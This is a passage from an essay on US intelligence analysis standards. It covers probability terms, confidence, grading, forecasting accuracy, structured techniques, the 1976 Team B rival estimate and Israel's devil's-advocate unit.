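8. Make accurate judgments, and do not avoid difficult ones to lower the risk of being wrong.
9. Use visual information where it helps.

The second standard includes a scale that pairs two sets of probability terms. An analyst must choose one set, and a product that mixes them needs a note explaining that the paired terms mean the same thing.

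| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scale leaves out 0 and 100 percent, so an analyst using it cannot claim complete certainty. It would have settled the argument among Kent's colleagues about "serious possibility". But its ranges are wide, so "likely" covers both a 56 percent chance, nearly a coin toss, and a 79 percent chance.

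In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament to coarser scales, including the one the intelligence community recommends. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. The forecasters had been making finer distinctions than the recommended probability terms allow, and some of those distinctions reflected real differences in likelihood.

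Readers also don't know the scale unless they are shown it. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues gave 924 people statements containing the ICD 203 terms. Without a guide, their interpretations matched the official ranges 32 percent of the time on average. Printing the range in brackets after each term raised this to 66 percent. Putting the ranges in a linked table or a pop-up note helped little. The directive does not require analysts to print percentages beside the terms.

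The directive bans analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Likelihood is the chance of an event, while confidence describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can have high confidence that the chance of heads is about even. An analyst with a single unvetted source may think an event is very likely and still have low confidence in that judgment.

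### One sentence, rewritten

The 2002 estimate's claim about mobile weapons plants comes down to this: "Multiple sensitive sources show that Iraq has mobile plants for making biological weapons." Using only facts that some part of the government had at the time, an analyst following ICD 203 could have written:

> Iraq probably has mobile plants for making biological agents. Almost all the reporting comes from one Iraqi engineer, and we have no regular access to him. Two other people have supplied one report each, and we have disregarded a third source, whom the Defense Department considers a fabricator. We have low confidence because the judgment depends on the engineer's honesty, which nobody has checked. He may have invented the plants. His account is technically plausible, but a well-informed liar could also have produced it. Questioning him directly or inspecting the sites he has named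 could change our judgment.

The revision replaces "multiple sensitive sources" with a description that lets a policymaker see how much depends on one man. It changes "has" to "probably has", which means 55 to 80 percent, and gives the confidence level in a separate sentence with a reason. The alternative is specific enough to test, and the last sentence names evidence that would help settle the matter, as the directive recommends.

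To write this version, however, an analyst would have needed the warnings about the fabricator and the engineer, which did not reach every analyst. An analyst who never received them could have described the sources carefully, left out the doubts in good faith and still earned a high grade. The sourcing standard applies to what the analyst knows, and compartmentation determines much of that.

The rewritten judgment is still wrong, since Iraq had no such plants, but it would have misled readers less, and they would have known what to check.

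### The 2007 estimate on Iran

The National Intelligence Council's *Iran: Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities* (2007) shows how much practice had changed since 2002. The agencies finished the estimate in November 2007, five months after McConnell issued the directive, and the government published the main judgments in December. It began with a page defining its terms and explaining how likelihood differs from confidence, although it placed the probability words along a line without giving percentages. Under new procedures, the agencies that had collected the intelligence also had to submit formal assessments of their sources' strengths and weaknesses.

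A table compared the new judgments with those of 2005. In 2005 the agencies had high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. Now they had high confidence that Iran had halted its weapons program in the fall of 2003, and moderate-to-high confidence that it was at least keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the entire program, and the main judgments included this disagreement.

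The drafters still had trouble being understood. In a footnote, they defined "nuclear weapons program" as design work and secret uranium work, which excluded Iran's declared enrichment of uranium, generally the hardest part of making a bomb. Much of the public discussion treated the halt as the end of the danger. McConnell told the Senate in February 2008 that he would have described the program differently if he could do it again. One sentence would also break the 2015 rule against mixing confidence and likelihood, because it gave moderate confidence to the earliest date Iran could have enough uranium for a weapon and also called that date very unlikely.

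Later evidence mostly supports the central judgment. The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in December 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003, and that some activities continued until 2009. But the US agencies had obtained new intelligence in 2007, which may explain the estimate's accuracy better than the standards do. A single estimate, whether this one or the wrong one in 2002, is also very little evidence of average accuracy.

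### How officials grade a product

Each year, ODNI reviews products on selected subjects or regions. Because the subjects change, a rise in the average grade from one year to the next may only mean that the later subjects were easier to write about. Each agency must also run its own grading program and report on it annually. ODNI's *Objectivity*, a public summary of this work, mentions evaluations of "hundreds" of finished products, a survey of analysts about objectivity and interviews with senior readers.

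The graders use a 26-page rating scale that ODNI has apparently not released. Tim van Gelder of the SWARM Project, an academic group that has tested the scale, describes how it works. For most standards, graders give a product 0 (poor), 1 (fair), 2 (good) or 3 (excellent). Two graders assess the product and agree on the marks, a third checks their work, and the graders add written comments. The results go into a database used to produce statistics and reports.

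Graders don't give a numerical score for the eighth standard, accuracy. They choose among "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", which describe how the author states a judgment, not whether it came true. This is understandable, because graders usually see a product long before anyone knows the outcome. But a clear, well-sourced judgment can get top marks and still be wrong, and van Gelder describes no step in which graders return to it later.

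Agencies differ in how much they review their analytic products. The Defense Department inspector general's *Evaluation of Controls over the Application of Analytic Standards* (2023) covered three military intelligence centres and US Cyber Command. No rule sets a minimum number or share of products to review. The three centres kept reviewing products during the COVID-19 pandemic, though less than before. Cyber Command, which is not part of the intelligence community and had reviewed products voluntarily, stopped in March 2020 and had not resumed three years later.

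New analysts at the three centres also went without training in the standards during the pandemic. One of the centres was the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, whose rocket experts had wrongly supported the CIA on the aluminium tubes. The pandemic was partly to blame, but the Pentagon also did not require the training for these analysts, and the best-known course, ten days at the Defense Intelligence Agency, had few places for outsiders. Several employees of the Army centre said that many soldiers arrived with experience of battlefield intelligence but not strategic intelligence. The inspector general checked training and procedures, so the findings do not show whether the centres' judgments suffered.

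### Do graders agree, and on what?

*Better Together*, a 2019 paper by Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues in the SWARM group, tested how consistently people grade reports with a rubric based on ICD 203. Fifteen graders assessed 64 reports that people had written about invented intelligence problems. Even after training, the graders differed too much for one person's marks to be a reliable measure of a report's quality. Averages across several graders were much more consistent, and the researchers recommended using at least three.

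Averaging helps because one grader's quirks partly cancel another's. If the correlation between any two graders' marks is 0.4, a standard formula puts the reliability of the average of *k* graders' marks at 0.4*k* / (1 + 0.4(*k* − 1)), or 0.67 for three graders and 0.77 for five. The official procedure also uses three people, but two of them discuss the marks before settling on them, so it may lose some of the benefit of independent opinions. Nobody outside the government knows how reliable the procedure is on real products.

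Agreement between graders is also not enough, because they can agree on the wrong thing. In a discussion after the SWARM experiment, graders described a temptation to tick boxes. For instance, working out what a paper assumes takes effort, so a tired grader may just check that the word "assume" appears. Three graders who all do this will agree closely. However, an earlier study by the group found that marks from the rating scale broadly matched experts' opinions of the same reports, which suggests that the scale measures more than appearances, but this is a fairly weak check because the experts belonged to the team running the study.

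Van Gelder also objects that some of the scale's standards bundle different things together, so a paper with excellent source descriptions and no account of its methods has to get a single mark for both. He says other standards overlap, because much intelligence work consists of finding the best explanation for some evidence, and judging the logic of such an argument requires looking at the alternatives, which a separate standard covers. He also thinks the scale suits few of its users, since 26 pages are too little guidance for a novice and a nuisance to an expert who could quickly spot what is wrong with a paper.

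An overall score makes these problems worse. It is unclear whether ODNI calculates one, though van Gelder would be surprised if nobody there did. Adding up the marks for the eight numbered standards gives a maximum of 24. A paper with hopeless logic and perfect marks for everything else would score 21, the same as a flawless paper without a chart. Multiplying the marks instead would give both papers zero. Van Gelder's colleague Mark Burgman prefers rules, such as not rating a paper excellent unless its logic is excellent, but someone would have to decide what the rules are.

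People inside the system also worry about box-ticking. Speakers at the 2020 conference feared that inconsistent emphasis on the standards had turned them into a compliance exercise, and said that managers often reward analysts for how much they publish. A more recent opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, warns that tradecraft could become "performative". In *Judgment Under tempo*, the naval intelligence analyst Justin Edmondson attributes the pressure to digital systems that reward speed and easily readable output, which he thinks can weaken analysts' restraint without causing any immediate error. These opinions are informed but not supported by measurements.

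Australia's Office of National Intelligence comes closer to checking results. Its analysts review their main judgments from the previous year, ask whether these still hold and whether anything surprised them, and then defend their work before a senior manager and a tradecraft team. This takes time away from new analysis, and an Australian official at the conference admitted it can lead analysts to think only a paper's main judgments matter. Hindsight bias is also a risk when analysts review their own work.

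### How accurate are analysts?

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Iraq's mobile plants did not exist, so someone who gave them a 97 percent chance of existing scores 0.97², or 0.94, and someone who said 65 percent scores 0.42. A 50 percent estimate scores 0.25 whatever the outcome.

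A forecaster can be well calibrated and still not be useful. Suppose 30 of 100 possible events happen. An analyst who gives every event a 30 percent chance is perfectly calibrated, with an average score of 0.21, but the reader can't tell which events to expect. A second analyst gives 60 of the events a 10 percent chance, and 6 of them happen. She gives the other 40 a 60 percent chance, and 24 happen. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her average score is better, at 0.15, because her forecasts show more discrimination, the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't.

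The best public study of real intelligence forecasts is *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), in which David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The forecasts came from a unit that Barnes had directed. It covered the Middle East and Africa and routinely attached numbers to its forecasts.

Both calibration and discrimination were very good. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones, and everyone did better on easier questions. The main fault was underconfidence, meaning events the analysts called probable happened even more often than their stated probabilities. Analysts were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Even so, they rarely gave probabilities between 40 and 60 percent. Mandel and Barnes were able to remove much of the error afterwards by shifting the probabilities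 towards 0 or 100 percent.

These results contradict the idea that intelligence analysts are generally overconfident, but they may not apply to American agencies. A unit that writes down numbers and lets researchers score them is probably unusual in other ways. Analysts also choose what to forecast, and they can leave out questions they have no idea about. And a unit with an excellent average could still be badly wrong on a single question that leads to a war, as in the Iraq estimate.

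*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a much larger study, points the other way. It analysed more than 60,000 judgments by nearly 2,000 national security officials from over 40 NATO members and partner countries, and found that the officials were heavily overconfident. When they put the chance that a statement was true at 90 percent, it was true less than 60 percent of the time. A short training improved their answers.

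The two studies probably found different results because the tasks differed. Friedman's officials answered survey questions on their own, without research. The Canadian analysts wrote about their own region, had time, and worked under managers who would read the result. If that explains the gap, expertise and review improve judgments a lot, and an agency should worry most about quick judgments outside an analyst's field. The contrast also supports Mandel and Tetlock's advice that agencies measure their accuracy before they choose a remedy.

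### Do structured techniques help?

The directive requires "reasoning techniques" that reveal and reduce bias, without naming any. In practice, agencies teach step-by-step procedures called structured analytic techniques. The best known, Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, is meant to stop analysts from collecting support for a favourite theory. The analyst lists possible explanations across the top of a table and items of evidence down the side. She then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation, looks for the explanation with the least evidence against it, and considers how the result would change if a key item were false.

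In its simplest form, the technique ignores how strongly each piece of evidence favours one explanation over another. Suppose three independent pieces of evidence are each twice as likely under explanation A as under B, but unsurprising under either. The analyst marks all three as consistent with both, so the table shows a tie. Together, though, they favour A by 2 × 2 × 2, or eight to one. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, A now has an 89 percent chance.

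Experiments have mostly been disappointing. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts either to use this technique or to work as they liked on a problem with a known correct probability. Analysts trained in the technique did not follow all of its steps. The evidence that it reduced bias towards a favoured theory was mixed, and it may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate.

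*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned the technique with others from the same cohort who had not. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained ones were slightly more accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and then averaging them across analysts cut the average error by 61 percent. Karvetski and Mandel (2020) tested the technique on a problem with less reliable evidence, which is closer to real intelligence work. Their 227 participants gave no more coherent answers with the technique than without it.

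Heuer's objection that only a test replicating real practice should count has some merit. The experiments used small problems with neat answers, and a team working for weeks on a real question might benefit from having to write down its alternatives. The same few researchers also ran most of the experiments. But the technique's supporters have no comparable evidence that it works, and if it works only under untested conditions, agencies have little reason to teach it so widely.

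RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) found that the agencies used the techniques more and more but did not systematically evaluate whether they worked. In a small pilot review of real intelligence products, papers that used the techniques generally considered a wider range of outcomes and implications than other papers did. The fourth tradecraft standard requires this, and policymakers may well find it useful, but considering more outcomes does not necessarily make a paper more accurate. Analysts who already think broadly may also be the ones who choose to use the techniques, so the techniques may not explain the difference.

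Some training does improve forecasts. From 2011 to 2015, the intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran a tournament in which teams forecast world events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, randomly assigned volunteers to receive less than an hour of training in techniques such as starting from how often similar events happen and averaging different estimates. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) reported in *Developing expert political judgment* that the trained group was 6 to 11 percent more accurate than the untrained one in each of the four years. The volunteers also received scores on their forecasts, which analysts seldom get.

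### Are outsiders and markets better?

The Good Judgment Project is known for the claim that its best amateur forecasters beat professionals with access to classified information. The columnist David Ignatius reported in the *Washington Post* in 2013 that these amateurs did about 30 percent better than the average for intelligence analysts. The comparison apparently used the intelligence community's own prediction market, a classified website where officials with clearances bet on future events and the prices serve as probabilities. Those officials traded voluntarily alongside their normal work, while the project used sophisticated methods to combine its best forecasters' answers. The figure therefore compares two ways of pooling opinions, and is weak evidence of how the amateurs would fare against finished intelligence products.

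Stastny and Lehner (2018) attempted that second comparison in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*. The reports did not give numbers, so five analysts who had not written the reports read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. By this measure, the market was significantly more accurate than the reports.

Mandel (2019) reanalysed the data and was not convinced. The five readers had also made their own forecasts, which were about as accurate as the market's even though each reader had worked alone. After they read the reports, their forecasts became slightly more accurate than the market's. Their estimates of what the reports meant also closely followed their personal opinions, so it is doubtful that those estimates measured the reports at all. The reports may have been more accurate than they appeared, but too vague for anyone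 to prove it.

### The missing comparison

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of US analysts' accuracy before and after 2007. Making one now would be difficult because many older judgments used words without agreed meanings and the questions have changed. A study would also need to score about 900 judgments from each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 80 to 85 percent in the share that prove right, at the usual level of statistical significance. That would be a lot of work but feasible, since two researchers scored 1,514 Canadian forecasts. Even if the study found a rise, the cause might be better satellites or easier questions rather than the standards.

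An easier test would be to check whether products with higher grades are right more often than other products on similar questions. ODNI already keeps the grades in a database, and the agencies keep the papers. A team with clearances would have to identify which judgments have since proved right or wrong, without seeing the grades, and then compare those results with the grades. If the grades did not predict accuracy, the standards might still be worth having, because policymakers can do more with a paper that is open about its sources. But the agencies would know that they needed another way to improve accuracy. The Canadian study and the experiments on averaging suggest starting with numerical forecasts and scoring them for accuracy.

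## What happens when a rival team gets the same secret evidence?

Analytic standards are meant to improve the work of the analysts who already cover a subject. In alternative analysis, someone is asked to develop a different interpretation of the same evidence. The best-documented American test of this method took place in 1976, when the CIA gave three panels, together known as Team B, access to its files on Soviet nuclear forces. The officials drafting that year's National Intelligence Estimate on the subject were called Team A.

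### Why the president's advisers wanted a rival team

The idea came from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, prominent citizens who reviewed the agencies' work. They included the physicists Edward Teller and John Foster and the head of Motorola, Robert Galvin. On 8 August 1975 they complained to President Ford about the previous year's estimate of Soviet forces for intercontinental war. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975), Foster said that its reassuring judgments about a Soviet first strike gave readers "unwarranted complacency". He admitted that the estimate might be right, but thought it overstated a single point of view on the basis of very few facts. He wanted two teams to do independent, competing analyses of important questions.

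Henry Kissinger, then both secretary of state and national security adviser, sympathised, because he had found that the agencies blurred their disagreements. But he warned that routine requests for two views would become "stylized", and he doubted any outsider knew enough to make the judgments. That morning he had told Ford privately that the board was "overdoing the strategic estimate a bit", according to the State Department's document collection *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*.

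*Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Garthoff's chapter in a CIA volume, shows that the board had reason to worry. In 1957 the agencies predicted up to 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, and the real number was four. They then overcorrected. In 1964 they predicted 400 to 700 missiles by mid-1970, and the Soviet Union had 1,371. Even the Air Force, usually the most alarmed, had guessed no more than 900. Garthoff finds it hard to understand why the drafters assumed Moscow would be content with a smaller force than America's, since the United States had itself built more than 1,000 such missiles for deterrence.

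Another correction came in May 1976, when the CIA doubled its estimate of Soviet defence spending. Its count of Soviet weapons stayed the same, but it now believed the Soviet Union produced them less efficiently. Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, told Ford that the change made "no difference in their force strength", but the correction did not help the agencies' reputation.

Calls for a rival estimate were by then ten years old. *Breaking the ONE*, Pulcini's history of the estimating process, describes a 1966 proposal for insiders and outsiders to reassess Soviet intentions together. A White House staff member dismissed it as "another Gaither panel", after a 1957 committee that had greatly overestimated Soviet nuclear forces. The Nixon administration later wanted analysts to say that a large Soviet missile, the SS-9, carried several independently aimed warheads, a finding that would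 have helped justify an American missile defence. They refused, but their 1969 estimate included dissents and compromise wording. In 1973 William Colby, the CIA's director, abolished the office that Sherman Kent had once run and gave its work to individual officers, partly to break the habit of consensus.

Pulcini therefore sees Team B as an unusually political episode in policymakers' long campaign for estimates that better met their needs. Some of those needs were legitimate, such as a clearer account of Soviet intentions, but an estimate that served policymakers better was not necessarily more accurate.

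### Colby refuses and Bush agrees

Colby's *Possible Revisions in the NIE Process* (1975), a letter to Ford that the heads of the other agencies unanimously endorsed, argued against the experiment. He doubted that a temporary group could produce a more thorough assessment than the whole intelligence community. He acknowledged that such a group could draw up scenarios of what the Soviets might do, but he thought intelligence officers also had a duty to say which dangers were unlikely, and feared that critics overlooked this. He said the agencies had just spent a day debating the evidence in seven critical areas, including missile accuracy. He suggested that the board read the new estimate before deciding what else to do.

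The board read it, found weaknesses and asked again in April 1976. By then George H. W. Bush had replaced Colby, and Ford was fighting off a challenge from the right wing of his party. Pulcini thinks this pressure is why Ford gave in. *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'*, a 2004 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, also says Ford pressed Bush to agree.

The rules appear in Leo Cherne's *Letter From the Chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board* to Bush. Bush's own deputy for the estimates, George Carver, drafted the letter, and Bush approved the draft with the note "let her fly!! OK".

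The rules were quite good in some respects. Each panel would see all the information available to Team A and work separately on the same schedule. The two sides would then exchange drafts and meet, with explicit instructions not to seek a compromise. Each could revise its work and comment in writing on the other's. Selected readers would receive both versions, and a group of senior officials would later review the exercise.

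Bush was to choose the panels after consulting a board committee of Galvin, Foster, Teller and William Casey. Three of the four had written the board's critique of the estimates that spring. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) found that board members took an active part in the selection.

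The exercise covered the accuracy of Soviet missiles, Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft, and Soviet strategic objectives. An earlier version of the plan had also included Soviet efforts to find American submarines. Foster had told Ford that the Navy did not want its information on that subject to reach the intelligence agencies. A rival team with access to everything the official analysts have may therefore still lack the same information they lack.

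### The two technical panels

Missile accuracy mattered because a missile in a concrete silo survives unless a warhead lands close to it. Analysts express accuracy as the distance from the target within which half of the warheads would land. Before 1976 the estimates put this distance at about 470 metres for the first Soviet missiles with multiple warheads. The accuracy panel argued that the missiles were more accurate than that. The agencies contested its conclusion at first, but their later estimates generally used about 400 metres.

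A seventy-metre difference in accuracy can substantially change how many silos survive an attack. Suppose a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within 470 metres. It would succeed half the time at the old accuracy and about 62 percent of the time at the new one, or 1 − 0.5^((470/400)²). If the Soviets fired two warheads at each of 1,000 silos, about 250 silos would survive at the old accuracy but only about 147 at the new one. This ignores missiles that fail and explosions that disturb later warheads. The United States would also still have had its submarines and bombers.

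The 1976 change in the estimate of missile accuracy was probably in the wrong direction, and it isn't certain that the panel caused it. According to Garthoff, Team B overestimated the accuracy of the two most important missiles, the SS-18 and SS-19, and American newspapers reported in 1985 that the CIA had lowered its estimate of the SS-19's accuracy. Garthoff also says that where later estimates seemed to adopt Team B's criticisms of particular weapons, the reason was new evidence.

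The air-defence panel thought the Soviet Union might be better at stopping low-flying bombers than the estimate allowed. The board had already made this case to Ford, at which time Foster said the share of Soviet air-defence exercises against low-level attack had risen from about 3 to 30 percent. No war ever tested those defences. Garthoff considers them ineffective against American strategic bombers, although he does not assess the panel's report. He also says the agencies misunderstood the purpose of the defences, because the Soviets had to defend against aircraft from Europe and Asia as well as bombers from the United States.

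The Senate committee nevertheless called the technical discussions the most rewarding part of the experiment, with give-and-take between the teams. It was judging the procedure, and a productive argument between specialists over the same measurements can still make an estimate less accurate. The committee did not try to determine which team was right.

### The Pipes panel

Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the third panel. It first met on 18 August 1976, according to the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976). Its members included Paul Nitze, a veteran defence official, and Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Several were well-known critics of the talks to limit nuclear arms and of détente, the policy of easing tensions with Moscow.

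Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) describes the panel's mandate as finding out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimates suggested. That is close to a lawyer's task of arguing one side, and a capable team with enough fragmentary evidence can usually make a good case for a false conclusion.

The panel mainly criticized American analysts for mirror-imaging, or expecting Soviet leaders to think like Americans. Because Americans saw nuclear war as mutual suicide, analysts assumed the Soviets wanted weapons mainly to deter an attack. The panel said the estimates relied too heavily on "hard" data from satellites and other technical sources, and neglected Soviet writings about strategy. It also objected that analysts looked at each weapon separately and so missed the combined effect of the buildup.

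It concluded from this that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war, wanted superiority in every branch of the military, and might believe they could achieve it. It warned of a threat that might peak as early as 1980 to 1983. It also saw no sign that civilian economic needs would restrain Soviet nuclear forces.

Garthoff checked many of the panel's claims about weapons and spending against what became known later.

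| What the panel expected or feared | What happened |
|---|---|
| 500 Backfire bombers by 1984 | 235 |
| A Backfire with a much longer range | The panel considerably overestimated its range |
| A mobile missile-defence system | The Soviet Union never fielded one |
| SS-20 missiles upgraded to intercontinental range | None |
| No economic restraint on nuclear forces | Leaders had just cut the rate of military spending and did not raise it for nine years |
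| Enough superiority within ten years for direct military challenges to the West | The United States still had more strategic warheads, and Mikhail Gorbachev was seeking disarmament |

The panel also found it ominous that the agencies had no evidence of a new Soviet method for finding submarines without sound, but no such threat appeared. Analysts made a similar mistake about Iraq in 2002, when they took the lack of evidence as a sign of successful concealment.

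This is a poor record, but Garthoff chose which of the report's claims to list, and he had himself drafted estimates and helped negotiate arms limits. A fairer test would have scorers judge every checkable claim from both the panel's report and the official estimate, without knowing which document each came from. Still, all the errors in the table are in the same direction, and numbers such as 500 and 235 leave little room for bias. Garthoff also finds that the official estimates of this period generally overstated the Soviet threat. If so, the agencies had already begun to overstate the threat when the board demanded a correction for the underestimates of the 1960s.

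The panel's claims about Soviet intentions are harder to judge. It was right that mirror-imaging was a danger, as the forecasts of the 1960s had shown, and that Soviet military doctrine called for the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. But an army can plan to win a war that its country's leaders think would be ruinous. In the early 1990s, researchers working for the Pentagon interviewed former Soviet officers and weapons designers. They concluded that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how much Soviet leaders were deterred from using nuclear weapons.

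### How much the estimate changed

The Senate committee rejected press reports that Team B had turned the 1976 estimate around "180 degrees". Garthoff finds that the direct effect was small, although the exercise made some of the CIA's statements about Soviet aims more cautious and encouraged those in the military agencies who already agreed with Team B.

The estimate contained sharper disagreements than before. According to the main text, the Soviets wanted to be in a better position than the United States if war came, but it left open whether they thought this was realistic. The military agencies dissented because they believed Moscow thought it could fight a nuclear war and dominate the world afterwards. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented in the other direction. Both dissents continued arguments that had begun before Team B existed, so it is hard to tell how much the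 panel contributed.

A second estimate followed in January 1977. In *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence*, Bush told its readers that the estimate aimed to help them understand the argument "rather than to resolve it". The estimate set out two lines of argument without naming the agencies behind them. In one, the Soviets had a program for achieving decisive superiority and expected to move closer to it within ten years. In the other, they took advantages where they could but had no realistic hope of a war-winning capability. The agencies agreed that Moscow had never accepted the American doctrine of mutual assured destruction, although it recognised mutual deterrence as a fact.

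This format avoided false consensus and showed readers exactly where the agencies differed. But nobody attached probabilities to the two arguments, so a president deciding how many missiles to buy learned what the experts were arguing about and very little about who was more likely to be right. By March 1980 the CIA's text had gone back to describing approximate parity, and the military agencies were still dissenting.

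### The Senate's verdict and the defence

The Senate committee thought outside review of estimates was legitimate and recommended that it continue, but with broadly representative panels and stricter supervision. It heavily criticised the objectives panel, whose organisers had made the outcome "predetermined" by selecting members from one part of the range of opinion. The panel also spent much of its effort attacking old estimates, although the agreed task was to produce alternatives to parts of the new one. The agencies made matters worse by sending relatively junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents. A one-sided account reached the press, although Bush and Cherne had both ordered secrecy.

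Senator Gary Hart went further and called the experiment camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. He pointed out that the official process already included dissenters, and that the Defense Department had more people on Team A than either the CIA or the State Department. On this view, it was wrong to describe the two teams as a complacent establishment and bold outsiders.

Two other senators defended the panel. Daniel Patrick Moynihan said that if the purpose was to find out why estimates had been too optimistic, it made sense to choose people who disagreed with them. By the same logic, a Team B formed in 1962 should have consisted of people who had doubted the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in missiles. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had judged the quality of the two reports without asking which was correct, something he thought was logically impossible.

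In Commentary's *Team B, The Reality Behind the Myth* (1986), Pipes argued that critics had misunderstood the panel, whose purpose was to present a different view. In October 1986 an official sent the article to all the national intelligence officers, who manage the estimates, and recommended it as "fascinating reading". Some of the agencies' staff had taken the panel's report seriously from the start. The CIA's draft assessment *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977) considered whether the report might be "a useful but unsteady step in the right direction". A CIA memo four days later agreed that the report gave a disturbing picture of the agencies' record and urged a study of Soviet grand strategy.

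Moynihan was right that a critic, like a defence lawyer, does not have to be neutral, but a trial balances the defence lawyer with a prosecutor and a judge. Wallop was also right that accuracy matters more than procedure, though this helps the panel less than he expected. Moynihan proposed judging each side by how well it predicted and explained events. In 1978, with the Soviet buildup continuing, he thought the official estimates had failed that test, but later evidence shows that the panel did worse.

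Critics also blame Team B for its influence outside the agencies. Anne Cahn and John Prados asked in *Team B*, subtitled "The trillion dollar experiment", whether the panel had contributed to the American military buildup of the 1980s. Its conclusions circulated widely. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Soviet nuclear forces, notes in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) that the Committee on the Present Danger, a campaign group, also argued that Moscow was seeking a first-strike capability. But the people making this argument had held these views before they saw any secret files, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan would have increased support for military spending anyway, so a trillion-dollar buildup is too much to attribute to one leaked report.

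### What was wrong with the experiment

The exercise, which the board called an experiment, could not have shown whether competition improves estimates. The Pipes panel differed from Team A in its members' opinions and seniority, in its mandate, and in its freedom to attack old forecasts with hindsight. If its report had been better, any of these differences could have been the reason. A better design would have included a second outside panel with the opposite leaning, or one chosen without regard to its members' views. Garthoff suggests that the agencies needed a more imaginative "Team C".

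Because the panel was chosen from one side, its conclusion was also nearly useless as evidence. Suppose that such a panel would say the Soviet threat was greater than estimated in 95 percent of cases where that was true and 90 percent of cases where it was false. A reader who had thought it 50 percent likely that the threat was greater should then raise that only to 51 percent. If a mixed panel would say so in 70 percent of cases where it was true and 30 percent where it was false, the reader should raise it to 70 percent.

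The panel's members were distinguished hawks before they read the secret evidence, so their hawkish conclusions are not impressive in themselves. Their arguments can still be useful. If a partisan points to an overlooked document, others can check it, whatever his motives. The panel's criticism of mirror-imaging was useful in this way.

There was no neutral judge either. The closest thing to one was a planned review by senior officials, but the president's national security adviser was to choose the officials in consultation with Bush and the board, the two parties to the dispute. President Carter abolished the board in 1977.

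The two teams also didn't agree beforehand on what would count as being right. They could have chosen thirty questions with dates, such as the number of Backfire bombers in 1984, and each written down a probability or a range. The agencies would have had a score for each team by the mid-1980s, and probably some early results by 1980. Instead, the panel wrote that the Soviets "may well expect" superiority, a claim that is hard to disprove. The leaks also did damage, because once newspapers had reported a contest between hawks and doves, anyone on either side who admitted an error would have helped their political opponents.

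### A permanent devil's advocate in Israel

Israel set up a standing unit rather than holding a single contest. Before the October 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence discounted signs of an attack because it was convinced that Egypt would not fight without better long-range weapons. In early October, Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov of the Southern Command wrote two papers warning that a large Egyptian exercise might be cover for a real offensive, but his superior did not pass them on.

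The government appointed a commission under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. It recommended ending military intelligence's near-monopoly on national assessments, partly by building up research at the Foreign Ministry and the Mossad, the foreign intelligence service. After the war, military intelligence also created a small review department, often called *ipcha mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely". Its officers see the same material as the main analysts, argue against the prevailing view and can send their papers straight to the head of military intelligence.

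This design fixes several of Team B's faults. The department does not belong to a political faction, it can argue in either direction, and its staff have time to learn the material. It also provides a way to bypass a superior like Siman-Tov's.

The Israeli intelligence department whose job is to disagree did not prevent the surprise of 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza. According to Israeli press reports, the department's head had warned in the preceding weeks that Hamas might start a confrontation, although most of the service believed Hamas was deterred. The public accounts do not credit him with predicting an invasion on anything like that scale. His papers remain secret, so outsiders can't tell how specific they were or how they compared with the department's other warnings. Since the department is expected to disagree, readers learn little from one of its warnings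 unless it is clearly stronger than usual.

A more specific warning came from an analyst who had no such role. The *New York Times* reported in November 2023 that Israel had obtained a Hamas plan for such an attack more than a year earlier. In July 2023, an analyst in the signals intelligence unit wrote that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel responsible for Gaza dismissed the scenario as imaginary. In both 1973 and 2023, someone close to the evidence sincerely believed the warning and could not get it accepted. Hindsight may make these cases seem more significant than they are, because people rarely look for sincere warnings about attacks that never happened.

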